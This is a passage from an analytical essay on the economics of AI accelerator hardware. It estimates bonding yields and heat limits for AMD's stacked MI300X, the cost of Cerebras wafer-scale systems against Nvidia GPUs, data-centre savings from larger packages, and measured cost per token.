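The cost of a failure depends on when the manufacturer finds the fault. Each of the MI300X's four stacks contains one base die and two compute dies, together worth about $150. If a test catches a bad stack before it goes onto the interposer, the manufacturer loses only those three dies. If the fault appears after the four stacks are joined, the manufacturer can lose all twelve dies, worth $595. If it appears after the memory is in place, the manufacturer also loses 192 gigabytes of HBM, worth about $2,900 at the price assumed for the B200.

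The same formula as for the B200's packaging failures gives the expected loss per working chip:

| Success per bond | Chips with all eight bonds good | Loss if each stack is tested separately | Loss if the fault appears after the stacks are joined | Loss if the fault appears after memory is attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | $65 | $300 | $1,760 |
| 98% | 85% | $25 | $105 | $610 |
| 99% | 92% | $12 | $50 | $290 |
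| 99.5% | 96% | $6 | $24 | $140 |
| 99.9% | 99% | $1 | $5 | $28 |

AMD saves $270 by using an older process for the base dies. If testing catches faulty bonds before the memory is attached, AMD keeps most of that saving even at a bonding success rate of 95 per cent. If faults appear only after the memory is attached, each bond has to succeed about 99.1 per cent of the time before the saving exceeds the loss. The equipment and labour for bonding cost extra in either case.

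AMD's success rate isn't public. Dhavaleswarapu says AMD builds its large processors "at high yields" but gives no number. *AccelStack*, a cost study by Bai, Fan and colleagues of AI chips with memory stacked on the processor, assumes a 95 per cent success rate per bond and calls that conservative.

### Heat

Two stacked layers of working silicon produce more heat per square millimetre of cooler than a single layer does. AMD puts the compute dies on top, nearest the cooler, so heat from the base dies has to pass through them. It also limits the heat by stacking compute on cache and input/output circuits instead of on more compute. Dhavaleswarapu explains that the MI300 shifts power between the layers as the workload changes, giving more to the compute dies when arithmetic is the bottleneck and more to the base dies and memory when data movement is.

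Measuring how much stacking slows a chip would require the same dies in stacked and unstacked versions, but AMD sells only the stacked one. *MFIT* (2024) simulates temperatures in each layer of the MI300A, the supercomputer version, but its purpose is to test a simulation method, not to find the chip's best speed. Dhavaleswarapu estimates that when the silicon of a single-layer chip is thinned so that power can enter from the back, its hottest spot gets about 1.2 times as hot, which reduces performance by 2 to 5 per cent. This gives some indication of how sensitive speed is to heat, but a stack has different problems.

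AMD's specifications suggest that heat hasn't slowed the MI300X much. Dividing peak compute by operations per clock cycle gives a clock speed of 2.1 gigahertz, up from 1.7 for the MI250X, its unstacked predecessor. The MI300X is also made with a newer process, so it might have run even faster without the second layer.

The MI350 comes in two versions with the same silicon. The air-cooled MI350X runs at up to 2.2 gigahertz and uses 1,000 watts, while the liquid-cooled MI355X runs at 2.4 gigahertz and uses 1,400 watts. The MI355X is clocked 9 per cent faster but uses 40 per cent more power, so in this range power consumption rises with roughly the fourth power of clock speed.

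If a designer stacked one compute die on another and the cooler could remove no more heat than before, each die would have to use half as much power, which would lower its clock speed to roughly 84 per cent of its original level. The pair would do about 1.68 times the work of one die for twice the silicon, or 16 per cent less work per dollar of silicon. The real loss could be larger because power falls more slowly at low clock speeds, and the die further from the cooler would be hotter. *Chiplet-Gym* (Mishty and Sadi, 2024), a design study of AI chips made from chiplets, allows no more than two layers because of the risk that heat would cause failures.

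A lower clock speed always reduces peak compute per dollar of production cost, because the slower chip costs just as much to make. But it can increase the compute a data centre gets per dollar of total cost of ownership. The MI350X has 8 per cent less compute than the MI355X and uses 29 per cent less power. If both cost the same to buy, the MI350X provides more compute per dollar once electricity, cooling and other costs that rise with power exceed about 29 per cent of total cost of ownership.

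### Comparing prices with Nvidia

AMD doesn't publish prices for these chips, but the MI300X has 1.32 times the peak eight-bit compute of the H100, so it offers more compute per dollar than a $26,000 H100 if it sells for less than about $34,400. By the same measure, the MI355X is better value than a $35,000 B200 at any price below about $38,900.

An AMD engineer quoted by Tom's Hardware said the MI355X was matching "the more expensive and complex GB200". In the training test behind that comparison, AMD's chip finished in 10.18 minutes and Nvidia's in 11.15, but AMD used four-bit arithmetic and Nvidia used eight-bit.

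Even reliable prices wouldn't isolate the effect of stacking because, as in the comparison with Google's chips, they include each company's profit margin. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Nvidia was charging about five times its manufacturing costs, and Epoch AI's later figures imply about ten times for the H100. If AMD charged five times its cost and Nvidia ten, AMD's chip would deliver twice as much compute per dollar even if both chips cost the same to make per unit of compute. AMD may also have to discount its chips to persuade buyers to move their software from Nvidia's.

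Production cost is a better test, and on that measure the MI300X has no clear lead. Its processor silicon and memory alone cost about $3,475 at the prices used here, which gives 753 trillion operations per second for each $1,000 before counting the interposer, bonding or assembly. The complete H100 provides 792 trillion. Most of the difference comes from the MI300X's larger memory.

### Memory stacked directly on the processor

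Stacking may reduce the cost of useful work more when the second layer is memory. Bai and colleagues model a chip with four memory dies bonded on top of an 800-square-millimetre processor die. The memory holds 64 gigabytes and provides 9.6 terabytes per second, nearly three times the H100's bandwidth. The processor has about 40 per cent of the H100's eight-bit compute, because the design devotes less area to arithmetic.

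They compare this chip with a simulated H100 running Meta's Llama 3 models. The stacked chip generates text up to 2.09 times as fast, and 1.36 times as fast when the answers are long. But it takes 2.33 times as long on average to read the prompt and produce the first token, a stage limited by arithmetic.

In one cost model, if a stack needs four bonds and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, 81 per cent of stacks work. For a production run of 200,000 chips bonded as whole wafers, the model attributes 41 per cent of total cost to memory, 23 per cent to the processor die, 22 per cent to design and other one-off costs, 12 per cent to bonding and 2 per cent to the package.

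Bai and colleagues compare costs only among their own stacked designs, so the comparison with the H100 here is rough. If their processor die costs about $460, like the same-sized die in the B200 estimate, the whole chip would cost about $1,500 without design costs, compared with $2,500 for the H100. Each production dollar would then buy about 2.2 times as much generation of long answers, but 30 per cent less prompt reading and 35 per cent less peak compute. The result depends on a simulation. It also assumes that memory costs about $12 per gigabyte, and the recent rise in memory prices would reduce the advantage.

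Splitting the stacked chip into four smaller stacks lowers its manufacturing cost by 38 per cent. But on an ordinary package without an interposer, the links between the stacks are so slow that this version, the cheapest, delivers the least performance per dollar of all the designs in the study. The version with one full-sized processor die is the best value for large production runs.

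## Cerebras and the wafer-sized chip

Cerebras uses a whole wafer as one chip, with no dies to bond, no interposer and no HBM. Memory and packaging make up most of the cost of a B200, so avoiding both should make computation much cheaper, unless what Cerebras has to buy instead offsets the savings.

### How the wafer stays in one piece

TSMC prints a Cerebras wafer as a 12 by 7 grid of 84 identical fields, each about 550 square millimetres. Wires cross the strips between fields, where a saw would normally cut, as Xie, Nanos and Kan explain in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis. The wires are in the same places in every field, so they line up with those in neighbouring fields.

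Defects are a bigger problem, because a chip this size can't avoid them. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* said that no wafer of the first version would ever be perfect, even on a mature process, and that Cerebras had copied memory makers by building in spare parts. According to Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), each core on the current design covers 0.05 square millimetres, about 1 per cent the size of an H100 core. The wafer has 970,000 cores and uses 900,000. If one is faulty, data goes around it and a nearby spare does its work.

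Some of that rerouting happens in the factory. Xie et al. report that each batch of wafers gets its own masks for the upper wiring layers, so the wires avoid faulty areas. Nearly every wafer ends up in a working machine, but the extra masks add significantly to its cost.

Cerebras calculates that defects disable 164 times as much silicon on a wafer of H100-sized dies as on its own wafer. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the Cerebras wafer would have 46 defects and lose 2.2 square millimetres. The 72 H100-sized dies would have 59 defects, each disabling a 6.2-square-millimetre core, for a total loss of 361 square millimetres. But that loss is only 0.6 per cent of the silicon in the 72 dies, so on these assumptions neither design loses much. The calculation leaves out defects that ruin a whole GPU die, which are the source of Cerebras' real advantage.

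### One wafer, whole or cut

The Cerebras chip covers 46,225 square millimetres. With 93 per cent of its cores in use, it has about 42,900 square millimetres of working silicon.

The same wafer has room for about 62 GPU dies of 800 square millimetres. At the 60 per cent yield assumed earlier for the B200, about 37 of them work, for a total of 29,800 square millimetres of working silicon. Cerebras therefore gets 1.44 times as much from each wafer.

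The gain would be 2.2-fold at a GPU die yield of 40 per cent and 1.2-fold at 70 per cent. Above about 86 per cent, the GPU maker would get more, because a square chip leaves a third of the round wafer unused and smaller dies fill more of it. Using Cerebras' own count of 72 dies per wafer would reduce the gain at 60 per cent yield to about 1.2-fold.

A 1.44-fold gain saves very little money. The two processor dies in a B200 cost about $900, and at Cerebras' rate the same area would cost about $630, a saving of 4 per cent on the cost of the chip. Xie and his co-authors put the price of a Cerebras wafer at around $20,000. The same working area in GPU dies would cost about $29,000. The $9,000 difference is less than 3 per cent of the $350,000 or more that they estimate for the parts of a complete Cerebras system, and the cost of custom masks offsets some of it.

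### Peak compute with and without zeros

Cerebras (2026) announced its current chip, the WSE-3 Turbo, in August. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) explains that the Turbo is the existing WSE-3 wafer running at twice the clock speed. A CS-3 system holds one WSE-3, and a CS-4 rack holds three WSE-3 Turbos.

| | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Area (square millimetres) | 46,225 | 46,225 |
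| Cores in use | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| On-chip memory | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 21,000 TB/s | 43,200 TB/s |
| Advertised peak (trillion operations per second) | 125,000 | 250,000 |
| Estimated 16-bit peak without sparsity (trillion operations per second) | 15,600 | 31,200 |

The advertised WSE-3 peak assumes sparsity, meaning it counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) says Cerebras has not disclosed a dense figure, which would count only the operations the chip performs. Xie, Nanos and Kan say the company assumes that seven of every eight multiplications can be skipped, so they divide the advertised peak by eight to estimate the dense figure.

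The chip's layout supports the figure of 15,600 trillion operations per second over 125,000 trillion. Lockwood lists each core as handling eight 16-bit numbers at once. If a core does one multiplication and one addition on each number per clock cycle, 900,000 cores perform 14.4 million operations per cycle. The clock would have to run at 1.1 gigahertz, an ordinary speed, to reach the lower figure, and at 8.7 gigahertz, four times the clock speed of AMD's MI300X, to reach the higher one.

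Cerebras didn't say in its announcement of the WSE-3 Turbo whether the chip's peak assumes sparsity, but doubling the clock speed doubles both the sparse and dense peaks. Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* claims 56 times the compute of Nvidia's B300. Dividing the Turbo's 250,000 trillion operations per second by 56 gives about 4,500 trillion, twice the B200's dense 16-bit peak, so the claim probably compares Cerebras' eightfold sparsity with Nvidia's twofold sparsity. Without sparsity, the ratio would be about 14, for a chip with 29 times the silicon.

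GPU dies do more arithmetic per square millimetre, which outweighs Cerebras's advantage in working area. If the 37 good dies from a cut wafer were Blackwell dies, they would provide about 42,000 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Cerebras's whole wafer provides 31,200 trillion at its new clock speed, and provided half that before. About half of its area is memory, and Xie and his co-authors suspect that keeping the cores small enough to tolerate defects also reduces the arithmetic it can do.

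### What goes into a system

The parts of a Cerebras system cost $350,000, though the wafer, its only large piece of silicon, costs $20,000. Power delivery accounts for some of the difference. A WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts, and 84 custom power modules, one for each printed field, convert the supply to the one volt that the wafer needs. Xie, Nanos and Kan believe that these modules cost nearly as much as TSMC's share of the system.

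Heat is another problem. Silicon and circuit board expand by different amounts when heated, and over 21.5 centimetres the mismatch would crack a normal package. Cerebras designed a flexible connector to go between the wafer and the board, along with its own cold plate and the tools to assemble them. The CS-3 needs nearly three times as much coolant per kilowatt as the reference design for Nvidia's NVL72 racks, and the coolant has to arrive at about 21 degrees Celsius. Nvidia's racks can use coolant at up to 45 degrees, so their operators can run without chillers for more of the year.

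Cerebras avoids HBM, but each system comes with a separate server that holds 6 terabytes of ordinary DRAM for conversations that don't fit on the wafer. Rising memory prices during the shortage led Xie and his co-authors to raise their estimate from $350,000 to $450,000.

Cerebras says the CS-4 has half as many components in each wafer module as the previous system and is easier to assemble. Xie, Shan and Chu expect the saving to offset the cost of higher-capacity power supply and cooling, which would leave the cost per wafer about the same. Cerebras also advertises up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3, but they find that power nearly doubles along with performance and expect efficiency to improve slightly at best.

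### What buyers pay

Public evidence on system prices is thin, and the estimates differ by a factor of four:

- The highest is $2.5 million for a CS-3, which The Next Platform calls its best guess. It starts from the $100 million price of Condor Galaxy 1, an earlier cluster of 32 nodes, or $3.1 million per node. That price included running the cluster. An even older figure, "$2 million+" for the first generation, comes from a press table in *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)*.
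- Xie, Nanos and Kan treat one wafer as comparable to about $1 million of Nvidia hardware. This is a round number for a chart.
- The lowest combines their parts estimate with the accounts in Cerebras' prospectus, published for its stock market listing in May 2026. In 2025 the company took in $358 million for hardware that cost it $205 million, so costs were 57 per cent of revenue. If parts were the only cost, a system with $350,000 of parts would sell for about $610,000, and one with $450,000 of parts for about $790,000. Labour and warranty work would raise both figures.

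The $2.5 million price looks too high based on the accounts, which are the most reliable of these sources. A system sold at that price and the same margin would cost $1.4 million to make, four times the parts estimate.

OpenAI's contract offers another check. The prospectus values it at more than $20 billion for 750 megawatts of computing capacity, or about $27 million per megawatt. That comes to about $670,000 per wafer at the CS-3's 25 kilowatts, or $1.15 million at the roughly 43 kilowatts a CS-4 uses per wafer. These figures include more than hardware, because OpenAI is buying several years of service. They also assume that the 750 megawatts cover only the systems.

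Nvidia's systems need a price on the same basis. The Next Platform puts the cost of Meta's 500,000 H100s at about $25 billion including servers, or $50,000 per GPU. Xie, Nanos and Kan list $1 million of hardware with 16 current Nvidia GPUs, or $62,500 per GPU. The Blackwell row uses this second figure on the assumption that those GPUs are B200s.

| System | Price | Dense 16-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | Peak per $1,000 |
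|---|---|---|---|
| H100 with its share of a server | $50,000 | 989 | 20 |
| B200 with its share of a server | $62,500 | 2,250 | 36 |
| CS-3, highest price | $2,500,000 | 15,600 | 6 |
| CS-3, lowest price | $610,000 | 15,600 | 26 |
| CS-4, per wafer, higher price | $1,000,000 | 31,200 | 31 |
| CS-4, per wafer, lower price | $790,000 | 31,200 | 39 |

The CS-3 probably offers about as much peak compute per dollar as an H100 and clearly less than Blackwell. The CS-4 is about level with Blackwell if its price per wafer hasn't risen much. Cerebras' lower margin helps explain why its systems compare better on price than on the cost of their parts. Nvidia keeps about 82 per cent of the price of a B200, while Cerebras keeps 43 per cent of its hardware revenue. The CS-4's parts cost about $14,400 per 1,000 trillion operations per second, five times as much as a B200's. The Cerebras figure includes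 the whole server, so the true gap is smaller, but it is unlikely to disappear.

The cost comparison between Cerebras and Nvidia depends heavily on how sparsity is counted. The Next Platform gives $23.4 million per exaflop (a million trillion operations per second) for a large CS-3 cluster, and its figures for Meta work out to $25 million for H100s. Both use peak speeds that assume the chips skip calculations with zeros, which multiplies Cerebras' peak by eight and Nvidia's by two. Without that assumption, an exaflop costs $187 million on the CS-3 cluster and $50 million on H100s.

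Nvidia also has an advantage in number formats. Xie, Nanos and Kan say most text generation is moving to four-bit arithmetic, and they list no faster four-bit mode for the wafer. They put a single Nvidia B300 at 13,500 trillion four-bit operations per second, not far below the rate of an entire WSE-3.

### The case for the wafer

Cerebras bases its case on fast communication rather than cheap arithmetic. Its founders write in the prospectus that "AI is a communication-bound problem" and that communication within a chip is thousands of times faster than between chips. The wafer's memory is SRAM, a fast type that sits among the cores. By the roofline rule, a WSE-3 needs only 0.74 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, compared with 281 for a B200. Generating text for one person takes about one operation per byte, so in theory it can keep the whole wafer busy.

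In tests by Cerebras, a CS-4 running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B produced more than 4,400 tokens per second per user, up to 30 times as many as GPU systems. Xie, Shan and Chu find that plausible. On leading models, they expect about 4,000 tokens per second from a CS-4, 2,000 from a CS-3, and realistically 100 from Blackwell, though it could reach 200 in theory. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) is an academic paper, but it cites Cerebras' press releases and product pages, so what it takes from them is not independent evidence.

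A 30-fold gain is far smaller than the 2,625-fold advantage in memory bandwidth that the prospectus claims over a B200. At 21,000 terabytes per second, the wafer could read a 14-gigabyte model 1.5 million times a second, so other delays must limit the speed. GPU systems also spread a model over many packages and combine their bandwidth.

Cerebras also needs less networking, because data that stays on the wafer doesn't pass through cables or switches. The CS-4 can also link wafers to each other directly. In Network World's *Cerebras reimagines AI cluster design with switchless CS-4 architecture*, Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research says this removes equipment that can use up to a third of a cluster's electricity. Manish Rawat of TechInsights points out that storage and links to other computers will still need ordinary networks.

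### Forty wafers for one model

The wafer's weakness is its memory capacity of only 44 gigabytes, little more than one 36-gigabyte stack of HBM3E. If memory accounts for half of a $20,000 wafer, each gigabyte of SRAM costs about $230, compared with about $15 for HBM, although SRAM is very cheap per unit of bandwidth.

By the round numbers above, $1 million buys one WSE-3 or 16 B300s. The wafer has about 160 times the memory bandwidth of the 16 GPUs combined, but the GPUs can serve many more users at once because they have about 100 times the memory capacity.

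A large model therefore needs many wafers. Xie, Shan and Chu calculate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs about 20 systems to accept texts of a million tokens, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. Those 40 systems would cost more than $20 million and use a megawatt. One GB300 rack has 20 terabytes of HBM, enough for the model and more than 19 terabytes of conversations. Xie, Nanos and Kan say five such racks cost about as much as 24 CS-3s.

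Cerebras can keep a wafer whole because every printed field is identical, but this also makes wafers hard to connect. Cerebras can't put communication circuits only along the edge. It would have to put them in every field, and most would sit unused in the middle of the wafer. The WSE-3 can move just 150 gigabytes per second in and out, a sixth of what a Blackwell GPU can exchange with others in its rack. The Turbo doubles the WSE-3's rate. Cerebras works around the limit by giving each wafer a few layers of the model and passing only the intermediate results between wafers, but each extra wafer delays every token.

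Cerebras can't easily add memory either. SRAM has almost stopped shrinking, so the move from a 7- to a 5-nanometre process raised capacity only from 40 to 44 gigabytes. The wafer is full, so more memory would mean fewer cores. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on the wafer in the CS-6, two generations from now. The company would then have to pay for the stacked memory and bonding it now avoids.

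### Paying for speed

Customers will pay a lot for fast text. Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 at six times the normal price per token for 2.5 times the speed. Xie, Nanos and Kan later measured about 70 tokens per second in fast mode and 40 in standard mode, which is only 1.75 times as fast. They still spent 80 per cent of their AI budget on fast mode in April 2026.

That price is evidence of what speed is worth, but not of what computation costs. Suppose a GPU cluster produces 100 million tokens an hour and sells them at $10 per million, while a wafer cluster that costs the same to run produces 25 million and sells them at $60 per million. The wafers earn $1,500 an hour and the GPUs $1,000, even though each wafer token costs four times as much to produce.

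The customer can also benefit. At these invented prices, a 20,000-token answer costs $0.20 on the GPUs and takes 200 seconds at 100 tokens per second. On the wafers it costs $1.20 and takes five seconds at 4,000 tokens per second. If someone paid $60 an hour is waiting, the faster answer saves $3.25 of their time for an extra dollar, although the customer gets less computation per dollar.

The wafer can also produce tokens more cheaply than GPUs, but only at high speeds. A GPU operator speeds up each user's text by serving fewer users at once, which raises the cost per token. At some speed, that cost exceeds the wafer's. Beyond a few hundred tokens per second, GPUs may not be able to compete at any price. Nvidia is trying to raise that limit with TileRT, software that trades throughput for speed on its GPUs.

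At ordinary speeds Cerebras is at a disadvantage. In May 2026 Xie, Nanos and Kan judged that it could serve only fairly small models economically. By August it was running OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells as an "Ultrafast" tier, according to Tom's Hardware. Xie, Shan and Chu expect OpenAI to limit that version to texts of 256,000 tokens instead of a million to save memory. Cerebras now proposes to split the work, with AMD or Amazon chips processing the prompt and the wafer generating the answer. A buyer who does that pays for HBM and its packaging as well as the wafer.

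## A few large packages or many small ones in a data centre

The argument for Cerebras's chips applies to any large package, though Cerebras is the extreme case. Every chip needs space in a server, a network connection and a share of a building, and part of the cost of these depends on the number of chips rather than on how much each one can compute. Using fewer, larger packages could therefore make computation cheaper even if the silicon costs as much per operation as before.

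Vladimir Nesov, who has written long-range forecasts of AI compute, doubts that silicon will get cheaper per square millimetre, because wafers are getting more complicated to produce. But he argues that a data centre with larger packages needs fewer of them, which makes everything around the chips cheaper per transistor. He thinks this plausibly helps in the short term, and that denser racks help in the same way.

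### What surrounds an H100

Nesov estimates that each H100 in a campus of 100,000 costs about $49,000 all in. He starts from a reference design for 1,024 chips, which costs $33,800 per chip for servers and $8,200 for networking. He then adds $2,000 per chip to connect many such systems and $5,000 for land, buildings, power and cooling.

The server figure includes the H100. At the $26,000 price used earlier, the rest of the server costs $7,800, so the buyer spends $23,000 of the $49,000 on things other than the GPU.

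Now suppose a new package has twice the compute and sells for twice the price. If everything around it still costs $23,000, the total is $75,000, compared with $98,000 for two H100s. Compute gets 23 per cent cheaper. The general rule is:

saving per unit of compute = f × (1 − 1/m)

Here f is the share of the total cost that stays fixed per package, and m is the factor by which compute per package grows. The first doubling of compute per package achieves half of the maximum saving possible from this effect.

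A chip that does twice the work usually needs more power and cooling. If the $5,000 for land, buildings, power and cooling doubles too, the new package costs $80,000 and the saving falls to 18 per cent. Energy figures in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) imply that an H100 and its share of the data centre use about 1.8 kilowatts, which costs roughly $5,000 over four years at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Counting this cost lowers the saving to 17 per cent if electricity use also doubles.

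Networking affects the saving more. A chip that calculates twice as fast may need twice the bandwidth to avoid waiting for data from other chips. If networking costs double along with the building costs, the saving drops to 8 per cent, before counting electricity.

Nvidia came close to the most favourable case with the B100, the first version of Blackwell. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that it would draw 700 watts, like the H100, and fit into existing H100 servers with almost no changes. But its two dies had to share the power that the H100 gave to one. The B200 draws 1,000 watts and needs a redesigned server. The GB200 draws 1,200 watts, 1.7 times as much as the H100, and has 2.5 times its eight-bit compute, so power costs rise, but more slowly than compute.

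### The same calculation for a GB200 rack

Patel and Nishball put the price of an eight-GPU H100 server at $190,000 for a typical hyperscaler (a company that runs very large data centres). A GB200 NVL72 rack costs $3.1 million. With networking, storage and other items, the server comes to $250,000, or about $31,300 per GPU, and the rack to $3.9 million, or about $54,200 per GPU.

These figures leave out the cost of the building. According to Wccftech, Morgan Stanley assumes that a 100-megawatt data centre costs $660 million and lasts ten years, while the GPUs inside cost up to $2.273 billion and last four. If the $2.273 billion figure refers to GB200 racks, the building costs about $12,500 per GPU, or about $5,000 for the four years the GPU lasts.

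| | H100, Nesov's estimate | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | $26,000 | $37,300 |
| Rest of the server or rack | $7,800 | $5,800 |
| Networking, storage and other items | $10,200 | $11,100 |
| Building, power and cooling | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total per GPU | $49,000 | $59,200 |
| Saving from doubling compute per package: everything outside the GPU fixed | 23% | 18% |
| Same, but building costs double | 18% | 14% |
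| Same, but building and networking costs double | 8% | 5% |

The split between the GPU and the rest of the rack is uncertain because it uses the GB200 price implied by Epoch AI's figures, and hyperscalers probably pay less. Patel and Nishball's price for a whole H100 server works out at $23,750 per GPU, which is less than the $26,000 assumed for the H100 alone. If the GPU cost less, the surrounding costs would be a larger share of the total and the savings would grow.

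The move from the H100 to the GB200 gives a more direct test. Networking, storage and other items cost $7,500 per H100 and $11,100 per GB200. That is $5,600 for each of the GB200's two dies, or $1,900 less per die than for the H100. The saving is about 6 per cent of the total cost of an H100. It may be slightly overstated, because the GB200 rack price already includes the fast links between the 72 GPUs.

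Hourly costs give a similar figure. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning a B200 at $1.73 an hour, or $0.87 for each of its two dies. An H100 in a server of the same size costs $1.17. The B200's lower purchase price per die, spread over four years, accounts for about $0.24 of the $0.30 difference. The remaining $0.06 is 5 per cent of the H100's hourly cost. This is a rough check, since the prices come from different years and sources.

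On those numbers, larger packages save more than they add to production costs. The GB200 saves $3,900 per package outside the server, while joining two Blackwell dies instead of packaging them separately costs about $1,260 extra to produce. But the buyer may not benefit. If Nvidia added its 82 per cent gross margin to the extra production cost, the price would rise by $7,000, more than the saving. At a packaging yield of 95 per cent, the extra production cost is only $460 and the price increase $2,600, so the buyer would save money.

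Nesov's argument also assumes that each small package would need as much equipment as a large one. But a designer could put two small packages on one board to share a processor, a power supply and a network port. Chip cost models are rarely enough to settle how much equipment small packages would need. The model by Graening and colleagues, for example, leaves out board costs.

### Replacing one GPU with four

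*Good things come in small packages* (Canakci, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft Research, proposes replacing each large GPU with several "Lite-GPUs", each with one small die. In its main example, four Lite-GPUs replace one H100, and each has a quarter of the H100's compute and memory.

They estimate that cutting the die to a quarter of its area raises yield 1.8-fold and lowers manufacturing cost by almost half. That yield gain is possible only if less than 56 per cent of the large dies work. At the 60 per cent assumed earlier for Blackwell dies, yield could rise at most 1.67-fold, even if every small die worked. The calculation also leaves out Nvidia's practice of selling dies with faulty cores switched off.

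Even the full saving would be small, because it applies only to the die. An H100's die costs about $470 to make, so halving that saves about $235 per H100 replaced. The four small packages still need high-bandwidth memory and interposers, whose total area would hardly shrink.

#### More edge for the same area

The second, more persuasive advantage is that smaller dies have more edge for their area, and connections to memory and to other chips leave a die along its edge. A square die of 800 square millimetres has a perimeter of 113 millimetres. Four square dies of 200 square millimetres, with the same total area, have a combined perimeter of 226 millimetres. This leaves room for twice the bandwidth per unit of compute, which would suit text generation.

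Canakci and colleagues used a roofline model to compare up to eight H100s with up to 32 Lite-GPUs running Llama 3 70B, GPT-3 175B and Llama 3 405B. Prompts were 1,500 tokens long. Each system had to produce the first token within a second and every later one within 50 milliseconds.

The Lite-GPUs, each with a quarter of the H100's memory and network bandwidth, fell behind as the models grew. Doubling the network bandwidth made up for the loss in reading prompts, and running the chips 10 per cent faster helped further. For generating text, doubling the memory bandwidth, to twice the H100's per unit of compute, put the Lite-GPUs ahead of the H100s. The extra bandwidth would cost money. The method also allows calculation, memory access and network traffic to overlap within each stage, which is hard to achieve fully on a real system.

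#### The network between them

Data that moves within one H100 would travel between four Lite-GPUs. The proposal relies on co-packaged optics, which place the parts that turn electrical signals into light within millimetres of the chip. Canakci and colleagues expect this technology to raise bandwidth between packages by a factor of 10 to 100 over the next decade. They suggest either linking each group of four directly, which leaves the existing network unchanged, or connecting all the Lite-GPUs through switches. Circuit switches, which set up a fixed path instead of directing each packet separately, could cut energy use by more than half.

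They call networking a small fraction of GPU cost and expect a net saving, but leave total cost of ownership for later work. Nesov's figures make that look optimistic. He puts networking at $10,200 per H100, so a rise of just over 2 per cent would cancel the $235 saved on silicon. If Nvidia cut its price to keep its margin at 90 per cent, the buyer would save $2,350, and networking costs could rise by 23 per cent before cancelling that saving. Replacing each network connection with four would probably raise them by more than 23 per cent unless the new optics are very cheap.

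Smaller GPUs are also easier to cool with air, and an operator can slow down or switch off a smaller part of the system to save power. When one fails, the system loses less compute. But if each small GPU fails as often as a large one, there are four times as many failures, and the total loss is the same. Small GPUs lose more in total if one failure stops every GPU working on the same model, as Canakci and colleagues say happens in today's large systems. Small GPUs improve reliability only if each one fails less often or the software can work around failures.

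Large systems have reliability problems too. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, partly because the copper links between each rack's 72 GPUs were unreliable. They expected this to improve fairly quickly.

### Small chips without HBM

*Chiplet Cloud* (Peng, Davidson and colleagues, 2023) goes further and removes both HBM and advanced packaging. Its design spreads the whole language model across the SRAM of thousands of small chips. SRAM is the fast memory that Cerebras uses. Each chip has its own package on an ordinary circuit board.

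One argument against interposers is that large models don't fit in one package. When many chips pass data around a ring to combine their results, the slowest link limits the speed, so fast links inside some of the packages help little. This argument applies less to methods that first combine results within a package and then send less data outside it.

For GPT-3, the paper finds that using chips of around 200 square millimetres instead of chips above 700 cuts total cost of ownership by a factor of 2.2 at the same required throughput. Silicon is the main expense in the designs it compares. In a B200, the processor dies account for only $900 of the $6,400 production cost, so a similar reduction in chip size would save far less.

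Their headline claim is that Chiplet Cloud produces a token for one ninety-seventh of the cost of rented A100s (Nvidia's GPU before the H100). Most of that has nothing to do with small dies:

| Source of the gain over rented A100s | Factor |
|---|---|
| Owning the chips instead of renting them | 12.7 |
| Memory system | 5.1 |
| Smaller dies | 1.3 |
| Larger batches | 1.2 |
| Better division of the work | 1.1 |

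The whole result comes from simulation. The best design for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, uses 13,056 chips and handles texts of at most 8,000 tokens. Agents now work with much longer texts, so a current version would need far more SRAM.

Peng and colleagues also conclude that chips account for most of the total cost of ownership. For an A100 bought at the retail price and used at half its capacity, they attribute 97.7 per cent of total cost to capital spending. If the operator could make its own A100s, the share would be 58.7 per cent. Their model assumes that servers last only 18 months, so electricity costs have little time to build up. If the A100 figures use the same assumption, a four-year life would lower the shares to about 94 and 35 per cent. An operator paying Nvidia's prices therefore saves most by getting cheaper chips, while one that can get them at production cost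 has more to gain from using less power.

### Measured cost per token

Benchmarks of real systems avoid many of these assumptions. The most detailed series began with *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025), a public test of many chips that SemiAnalysis later renamed InferenceX. It calculates the cost per token at each speed by dividing a system's hourly cost by the number of tokens it produces in an hour.

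The table shows results for DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, running in eight-bit numbers and producing answers of about 1,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis assumes that a hyperscaler owns the hardware and pays $1.17 an hour for each H100 and $1.86 for each GPU in a GB200 rack. It uses the same prices for the tests with shorter prompts.

| Prompt (tokens) | Speed (tokens per second per user) | H100, per million tokens | GB200, per million tokens | H100 cost ÷ GB200 cost |
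|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 54 | $0.59 | $0.082 | 7 |
| 8,000 | 77 | $1.45 | $0.091 | 16 |
| 8,000 | 100 | $2.18 | $0.11 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 41 | $1.21 | $0.10 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 70 | $4.20 | $0.12 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 99 | $13.90 | $0.22 | 63 |

At those hourly costs, the GB200 has only 1.6 times the H100's peak eight-bit compute per dollar. The rest of the gain comes from the GB200 system being able to use a larger share of its peak. The second die accounts for part of the gain, but several other things changed at the same time.

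#### Links across the rack

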